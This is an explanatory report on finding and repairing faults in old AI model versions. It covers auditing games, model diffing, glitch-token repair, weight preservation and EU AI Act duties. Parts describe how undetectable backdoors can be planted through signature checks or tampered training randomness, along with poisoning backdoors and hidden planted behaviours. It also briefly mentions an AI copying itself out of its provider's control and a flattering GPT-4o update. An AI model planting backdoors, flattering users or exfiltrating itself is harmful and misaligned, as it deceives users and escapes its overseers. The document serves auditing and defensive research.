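Auditors can do much better when a model has few inputs. In their main experiment, Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about each patient. They then made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, others treated a known risk factor as protective, and others predicted a sudden jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could query the models but could not see their weights, and nobody told it that some had planted flaws.

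The auditor found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, and an audit took a median of 16 minutes. Its three attempts on each model always agreed, so all three misses were on the same flaw. Repeating an audit with the same auditor would therefore not have helped here. Combining the work of several agents did help in Anthropic's game, because one agent often missed what another found.

A script written for these kinds of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that a program could check failed the check. Most of these described real but small jumps in the predictions. A developer given such a list for an old version would still have to work out which reports mattered.

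The flaws were also large and common. For example, the underestimated groups included 6% to 13% of patients, and the flaw turned a true risk of 50% into a prediction of 27%. A language model accepts almost any text, and a fault that affects one query in a million would be much harder to find with a few thousand queries.

### Planted and natural faults

Auditors in an auditing game usually know that the model has a fault and can stop when they find it, but someone who inspects an old version doesn't know whether it has one fault, hundreds or none. The way researchers plant a fault can also make it unusually easy to see.

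Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that other training steps had given a narrow speciality, such as false facts about baking cakes. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text.
2. Subtract the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's for the first five tokens, and average the differences.
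3. Translate the average difference into related words, and add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated prompts.

When the researchers added the difference, the model trained on baking facts began to write about cakes, even though the web texts had nothing to do with them. An agent with these results and five queries identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 queries but without the results did so for only 39%.

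The traces are probably a side effect of training on a single subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The "mcg" fault came from ordinary training on a huge variety of texts, so this method would probably not reveal it.

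Some planted faults are hard to find because they barely show. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller models that accompany AuditBench. Only seven displayed their documented behaviour in more than half of their answers to trigger prompts and clearly more often than an unmodified model. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may not have missed much. The check did not cover the larger models used for AuditBench's main results.

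The most direct evidence on natural faults comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour in models' answers to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function that picks a random number, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but the code didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 answers.

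The researchers then asked another agent to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. It could read the conversation and, in some trials, use one of three interpretability tools. None of the tools improved its predictions for either model in the main test, although all three had been useful in games with planted faults. The tools usually detected both the behaviour and the concept that the edit changed, but their outputs hardly ever included a statement that one caused the other. One tool's outputs contained such a statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

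This experiment tested how well the tools explain a behaviour that someone has already noticed. The tools might still help an auditor decide where to look. But editing the prompt and rerunning the model revealed the cause of Gemma's error without access to its internals, and a full investigation of this kind costs about $1 to $2.

### Comparing the internals of two versions

Subtracting activations is a simple form of model diffing, which means comparing the internals of two models to find how they differ. Developers could use model diffing to study an old version and its successor without knowing in advance which behaviour to test. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that it might have exposed the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o before its public release, though nobody has shown this.

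Subtracting one model's activations from the other's only works if the two sets correspond. For models with different designs, researchers can use a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns one dictionary of features for both models. Ordinary crosscoders tend to treat features as shared, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model. In a test with artificial data, their method found more of the real differences but also produced more false ones.

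They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen had a feature, absent from Llama, connected with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Steering the model with this feature could turn censorship of sensitive topics on and off. Llama had a feature for the idea that America is superior to other countries.

A developer who compares the dosing model with its successor might find a feature that only the old version has and that is active on Portuguese prescriptions. This would be a good clue that the old version handles them differently. The developer would find the feature only if the comparison included such prescriptions, because a feature that never becomes active cannot be compared. The developer would also have to notice it among many harmless differences, such as a change in writing style.

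If the successor has the same fault, the comparison is unlikely to reveal it. Suppose a layer's activations are the sum of a part that both versions share, *s*, and a part specific to each version, *o* for the old one and *n* for the new one. The difference is then:

(*s* + *n*) − (*s* + *o*) = *n* − *o*

Anything in *s* disappears, including the fault. In a crosscoder, the fault would still be somewhere among the shared features, but these make up most of a dictionary with 131,072 entries. A developer looking for differences has no reason to read them. Comparing the two versions' outputs has the same limitation.

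Comparing the old version with an unrelated model could avoid this problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B with an open-weight model from OpenAI, and found a feature for Communist Party positions in the DeepSeek model. Comparing the DeepSeek model with Qwen3-8B itself might have missed the feature, because both have something like it. But a comparison of unrelated models would produce many more differences to sort through.

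### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A better inspection tool might find more faults, but there is a theoretical limit to what any tool can guarantee. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision. It can then sell applicants tiny changes to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantee approval.

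The company can hide the backdoor using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but a program can check. It adds a signature check to the model. If part of the application forms a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the decision the applicant paid for. Otherwise, it behaves normally. Querying the model won't help the bank find an application that triggers the backdoor, unless the bank can forge signatures. This method works for any model, but someone who can examine the weights may still find the signature check.

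Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that remain hidden from someone who has the weights and the training data. The company training the model uses the agreed data and training method but tampers with the random numbers that training starts from. No efficient algorithm can then tell the result from an honestly trained model, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. It does not show that someone could do this to a large language model through ordinary training.

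The result rules out a general inspection method that can certify any model from an untrusted developer as free of backdoors. It has little bearing on accidental faults. Nobody chose a secret key for the "mcg" fault, and a nurse can trigger it with an ordinary prescription. Ordinary inputs must almost never trigger an undetectable backdoor, because its effects would reveal it. Accidental faults can still be extremely hard to find, but for other reasons, such as a rare trigger or a search in the wrong place.

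Defenders can sometimes uncover even deliberate backdoors. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can only add examples with chosen answers to the training data. Because the model has to learn the trigger rule from these examples, a defender with the weights and as many correctly labelled examples can learn the rule too by repeating the attacker's training. In experiments with four language models, no backdoor both worked well for the attacker and resisted this reconstruction.

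Kaneko's result is about working out a backdoor's full trigger rule, not discovering that the backdoor exists. The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and nobody has yet recognised any such inputs for a latent fault.

### Who can inspect an old version

Most outsiders can't use any method that needs the weights, because the providers of the leading commercial models don't publish them. The weights of specialised models are often unpublished too. Liu and Yang note that commercial clinical models are often available only through an interface that returns predictions.

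| Who is looking | Can examine the weights | Can query the version | Can search the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, if it has kept them | Yes, if it has kept the weights | Yes, if it has kept the data |
| Outsider, open weights | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer published it |
| Outsider, hosted version in service | No | Yes, within the provider's limits | No |
| Outsider, hosted version after retirement | No | No | No |

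AuditBench suggests that losing the ability to query a model when it is retired may matter more than not having its weights before then, because the three best tools in AuditBench did not use the model's internals. Someone who saved the old version's answers can still read them, but cannot edit a prompt and see whether the failure disappears. For example, the investigation of Gemma's error needed 30 new answers for each edited prompt.

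Retirement also prevents outsiders from testing a model with methods developed later. Land and Bartolo could look for glitch tokens in GPT-2 in 2024, five years after its release, because OpenAI had published the weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same with the retired `gpt-4-0314`. If a new tool reveals a serious fault in a current model, outsiders will have to rely on OpenAI to find out whether `gpt-4-0314` had it too.

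## What can be done about a fault in a version that will not be retrained?

A developer who learns of a fault in an old version could change the weights, but the usual options for dealing with a fault are unattractive. *FORGE* (2026), which presents a method for repairing language models, lists them as retraining from scratch, fine-tuning broadly at the risk of breaking correct behaviour, or tolerating the defect. Its own method makes smaller edits, each traceable to a particular prompt, but even a small edit to the weights creates a new version. As Tang and colleagues point out, providers usually run a frozen model inside production software that they have already verified, and changing the model's internals can invalidate that verification. They can avoid this by changing only the software around the weights.

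### Four repairs around the weights

The hypothetical dosing model reads "mcg" as milligrams in Portuguese text. A provider could try four repairs.

| Repair | What it does about "mcg" | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Change the tokens | Gives the model the same letters as different tokens | The failure, if the confusion comes from the Portuguese context rather than the token |
| Add an instruction | Tells the model that "mcg" means micrograms | Answers in which the model ignores the instruction |
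| Filter | Blocks Portuguese questions with "mcg", or answers with implausible doses | Users get no answer, and unusual spellings may get through |
| Route | Sends Portuguese prescriptions to the successor | The successor's own faults |

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the quickest repair, and customers can do it themselves. OpenAI used one to suppress mentions of goblins in Codex. But an instruction may only make the failure rarer, for example by reducing wrong doses from one in five answers to one in 50. It also lengthens every request. At 10 million queries a day, a 30-token instruction adds 300 million tokens, which would cost $900 a day at the price assumed earlier. And it could spoil correct answers if the model starts misreading milligrams as micrograms in prescriptions.

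The number of correct answers a filter blocks depends on how precisely someone has described the trigger. Suppose again that one query in 200,000 contains the trigger and that the model fails on one in five of those. At 10 million queries a day, 50 contain the trigger and the model fails on 10 of them. A filter that blocks all 50 prevents the 10 failures but also blocks 40 correct answers. A filter that checks every answer for implausible doses can work without a description of the trigger, but if it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, it blocks about 10,000 good answers a day.

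Routing sends a query to another model, so the user gets an answer instead of a refusal. Sheng and Lu gained little from routing risky inputs this way, because the second model made errors of its own. Routing should work better when the trigger is known, since the provider can first test the successor on queries that contain it. The customer then gets some answers from a version they didn't choose, and the repair lasts only as long as the successor stays in service.

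### How GlitchPatch works

Glitch tokens suit this kind of repair well because testers can list the triggers. Tang and colleagues' GlitchPatch, published in October 2026, changes the tokens the model receives without changing the text. One model they tested described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but when they left out the space, the name became a single glitch token and the model described a game about building forts.

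A glitch token can sometimes be repaired by deleting the tokenizer's rule for producing it, so that the string stays in smaller pieces, but this can also break normal tokens. When Tang and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8-27B, it fixed 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 10% and 6% of the normal ones, and both models ended up with more faulty tokens than before. For example, deleting the rule for the glitch token "rastructure" also prevented the tokenizer from building the longer normal token "Infrastructure".

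GlitchPatch keeps all the tokenizer's rules and makes its replacements afterwards. A developer prepares them in advance:

1. Find the glitch tokens with the repetition, spelling and length tests described earlier.
2. For each glitch token, search the vocabulary for sequences of normal tokens that spell the same string, with at most eight extra tokens.
3. Rank the sequences by how often their tokens, and neighbouring pairs of tokens, fail a few quick tests. Keep the best eight.
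4. Try each of these in complete prompts. A sequence has to pass one check each for repetition, spelling and length, and 12 further prompts determine its score.
5. Test the sequence with the highest score on four new prompts. If it passes them all, add it to a table of replacements. Otherwise, leave the glitch token as it is.

When a user sends a request, the tokenizer splits the text as usual. A program then looks up each token in the table and swaps in the replacement if there is one.

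The score in step 4 rewards a sequence for prompts it fixes and penalises it for prompts it breaks:

score = (prompts fixed ÷ 12) − 2 × (prompts broken ÷ prompts passed originally) − 0.02 × (tokens added ÷ 8)

Suppose the original token passes six of the 12 prompts, and a sequence with two extra tokens fixes five of the other six. If the sequence breaks none of the six that passed, its score is 0.41. Breaking one lowers the score to 0.08, which is still above the minimum of 0.05. Breaking two lowers it to −0.26, and GlitchPatch rejects the sequence.

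### What GlitchPatch fixes and what it leaves

Tang and colleagues tested GlitchPatch on ten open-weight models and compared it with three methods that intervene inside the model. GlitchCleaner adds a small set of trained weights, GlitchEdit changes the embeddings of glitch tokens, and GlitchProber corrects the values in intermediate layers while the model runs.

| Method | Glitch tokens fixed, average | Normal tokens broken, out of about 1.58 million | Average preparation time |
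|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 0 | 0.9 hours |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 713 | 10.4 hours |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 182 | 4.3 hours |
| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 382 | 2.2 hours |

GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because text without a listed glitch token reaches the model unchanged. The other methods broke very few, so GlitchPatch's main advantages are its higher fix rate and that a provider can undo the repair by deleting the table.

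GlitchPatch can have side effects when a request contains a listed token. Across four standard benchmarks and the ten models, 489 items contained one, and GlitchPatch corrected five answers and spoiled two. In another test, with three models and 1,500 questions about the words next to a repaired token, six answers improved and seven got worse. Requests with a replacement took 0.3% to 0.7% longer in the three models measured.

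A repaired token may still cause trouble. The repair raised average accuracy on the three practical tasks described earlier from 45.2% to 67.8%, so about a third of the answers were still wrong. Some of those might have been wrong even without a glitch token, because obscure names are difficult. Tang and colleagues also put glitch tokens into harmful requests, and the repair reduced three models' rate of unsafe answers from 23.4% to 6.1%.

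GlitchPatch left 3,681 of the 29,451 glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B unfixed. For 1,473 of them, the vocabulary had no usable alternative. Most of the others had alternatives that improved the answers too little, or that passed the preparatory tests but failed the final one. GlitchPatch also cannot help when the fault affects what the model writes, because it changes only the input. Each table fits one set of weights, so a company that has fine-tuned the model needs a new one. Building a table took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips.

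### When customers want a version that does not change

A company that specifies a snapshot in its code has chosen stability, but every repair changes some of the model's answers. Anthropic's promise about model IDs covers only the weights, so none of the four repairs would break it, but customers may have expected more than unchanged weights.

A hospital that noticed the dosing model's error might have programmed its own software to divide doses in Portuguese prescriptions by 1,000. If the provider then repairs the fault without telling anyone, the hospital's software will make correct doses a thousand times too small.

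Silent repair reaches every customer at once, including those who no longer read the provider's announcements. It also doesn't reveal the trigger to attackers, which matters most for a security hole. But researchers who repeat an old experiment may get a different result without knowing why, and people who run the same weights elsewhere don't learn that their copies have the fault.

The provider could instead offer the repaired version as a new dated snapshot. Customers can test it before they switch, and the old name keeps its old behaviour. A new snapshot is usually expensive to serve, but here both names can use the same weights, with the repair switched on for only one of them. But customers who do nothing keep the fault, and many wait until the old version's end date forces them to switch.

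Notifying customers of a fault without repairing it is the cheapest option. It makes sense when no reliable repair exists, or when customers are better placed than the provider to deal with the fault. For example, a hospital knows whether it handles Portuguese prescriptions, but the provider may not. However, a notice helps only the customers who read it and act on it, and it may also help attackers.

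For most faults, releasing a new snapshot with a notice seems best because it lets customers choose whether to switch. The "mcg" fault can kill, so there is a strong case for immediately repairing the model under its old name. The provider should then announce the repair, preferably just beforehand but at least the same day, so that the hospital can remove its own correction. It could also let researchers switch the repair off.

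### What retirement ends

Retiring a version ends its failures in the provider's own service. It doesn't affect downloaded copies, other platforms that set their own end dates, or successors that inherited the fault, as GPT-5.5 inherited the goblins. Caswell (2026) reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that retirement almost never means deletion, and that some models disappear from an app but keep running behind the scenes.

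Retiring a version early may prevent very little harm if its fault is rare. In the earlier example, a version with 10,000 queries a day fails about four times a year because of the fault. Retiring it a year early prevents those failures but moves 3.65 million queries to a successor that has its own faults. Early retirement is worthwhile if the failures are dangerous or the successor is clearly better.

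Retirement can also end outside testing, as it did for `gpt-4-0314`, so customers may be unable to find out whether past answers need correcting.

### Preserved weights and later testing

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) addresses part of this problem by promising to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models the company uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wants to be able to make past models available again. It lists several downsides of retiring models, including losses to research and to users, safety risks, and possible risks to the models' welfare. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, on 5 January 2026.

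Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights makes later testing possible, but it doesn't require the company to run any tests or give outsiders access. In 2025, Anthropic said only that it was exploring whether to keep select models available after retirement, once this became cheaper and simpler. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praises the commitment as going beyond anything he has seen at other AI companies, but thinks much more is needed to preserve practical access to old models.

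The promise is also limited to the weights and a report on each retired model, which includes an interview with the model. A faithful test needs the tokenizer and working serving software too. Otherwise, a wrong answer in 2030 could come from newer software rather than the old weights. Investigating a training error, such as the one in the Claude models, would also require training records.

Cost is a weaker obstacle to testing than to public access. Anthropic explains that the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. In comments on the forum copy of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, one reader suggests restarting old models from time to time, and another expects this to cost almost as much as running them continuously. One reply was that most of the expense probably comes from serving millions of users, so a monthly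 run would need very little computing unless the software was hard to reinstall. This is convincing for testing, since the computing for the 1,000-item test described earlier costs only about $90. A provider could also run outsiders' tests and return the answers without releasing the weights.

Some models may be too dangerous to keep. *On model weight preservation*, a forum post, argues that keeping the weights of a severely dangerous model could be reckless because someone might steal them or the AI might copy itself out. This is a reason to delete a model that could help someone build biological weapons, but not a model that confuses two units of measurement.

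### Can anyone repair a downloaded model?

Critics of open-weight releases argue that the developer can't update a model's safeguards after people have downloaded it. Users can switch off filters that run outside the model, and they can weaken built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. Defenders reply that users can patch their own copies or replace them with a newer version.

Releasing a repair works for accidental faults but not for deliberate misuse, because users choose whether to install it. A hospital that runs a dosing model wants correct doses and will gladly install the repair. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison will not install a better safeguard, and can keep the old copy indefinitely.

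Even a repair for an accidental fault has to reach the people who need it. If 1,000 organisations run copies of a model, half of them see the notice and 60% of those install the repair, 700 organisations still have the fault. By contrast, a provider could repair a hosted version for all of them at once. Users of fine-tuned or renamed copies are even harder to reach, because they may not know which base model they have. But users of open weights don't have to wait for the developer. Anyone with suitable hardware can look for glitch tokens in an old model and build a GlitchPatch table for it.

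Since later correction is so unreliable, work before release matters more. The UK's AI Security Institute regards careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the model as the two most important techniques for open-weight models. A model that never learned something dangerous doesn't need a filter that users could remove. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for stricter conditions before the release of more advanced models. These measures would not reliably catch a fault as rare as "mcg", because nobody would know to look for it.

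### What EU law requires for old versions

The EU's AI Act treats old and new versions differently. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months for sensitive uses, such as hiring, and by 12 months for regulated products, such as medical devices. A commentary on *Article 111* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The table shows what the amended text, as printed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, means for systems and models already on the market.

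| Already on the market | What its provider has to do |
|---|---|
| High-risk system from before the new dates, design unchanged | Nothing under the high-risk rules, unless public authorities are meant to use it |
| The same system after a significant design change | Comply |
| High-risk system meant for public authorities | Comply by 2 August 2030, even without changes |
| General-purpose model from before 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
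| System from before 2 August 2026 that generates text, images, audio or video | Mark its output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |

The rule for unchanged high-risk systems could discourage repairs. A manufacturer who redesigns an old system to remove a fault may become subject to the high-risk rules, which do not apply if the system is left unchanged. A narrow filter or a GlitchPatch table would probably not count as a significant change in design, but replacing the model might.

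For systems that the rules do cover, the duty most relevant to latent faults is monitoring. *Article 72* (AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's online edition of the amended text) requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance "throughout their lifetime" and to check that the systems still comply. The duty continues after a successor appears. It falls on the company that provides the system, such as a maker of prescribing software, which may not be the company that trained the model. The article doesn't specify which tests to run or how often. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans, which could recommend that providers run new tests on old versions.

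Article 73 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days in the gravest cases, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A fault that has harmed nobody, or whose harm nobody has noticed, does not trigger this duty.

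After the report, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that changed a filter without telling them, to see whether the failures stopped, could break this rule.

Article 73 officially took effect on 2 August 2026, but the chapter that defines high-risk systems applies only from the later dates, so its reporting duty probably has little practical effect until then. It would also not cover most overdoses caused by the dosing model. If the prescribing software is a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and injuries fall under the rules for medical devices.

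General-purpose models get a transition period only if they were on the market before 2 August 2025. GPT-5 came out five days after that date, so it had none. The last GPT-4o snapshots did, but OpenAI plans to retire them in January 2027, before the period ends. The transition therefore matters more for older models that stay available, including many with open weights. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that a modified version gets the same extra time as the original if both were on the market before August 2025, and that neither gets it if both came later. An old model that a company modified after the date fits neither case.

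Most of the EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models concern documentation, and a provider can fulfil them without repairing anything. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

The Act's bans apply to old systems as well. The amending law, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material and those that foreseeably produce it and lack adequate safeguards. The law's explanatory introduction lists possible safeguards, including filters, prompt guardrails and output controls, all of which a provider can add without retraining.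 If users get around them, the provider has to correct the problem as far as is reasonable given how it released the system, for instance as open source. A developer that has released the weights may therefore have to do less than one that still controls the service.
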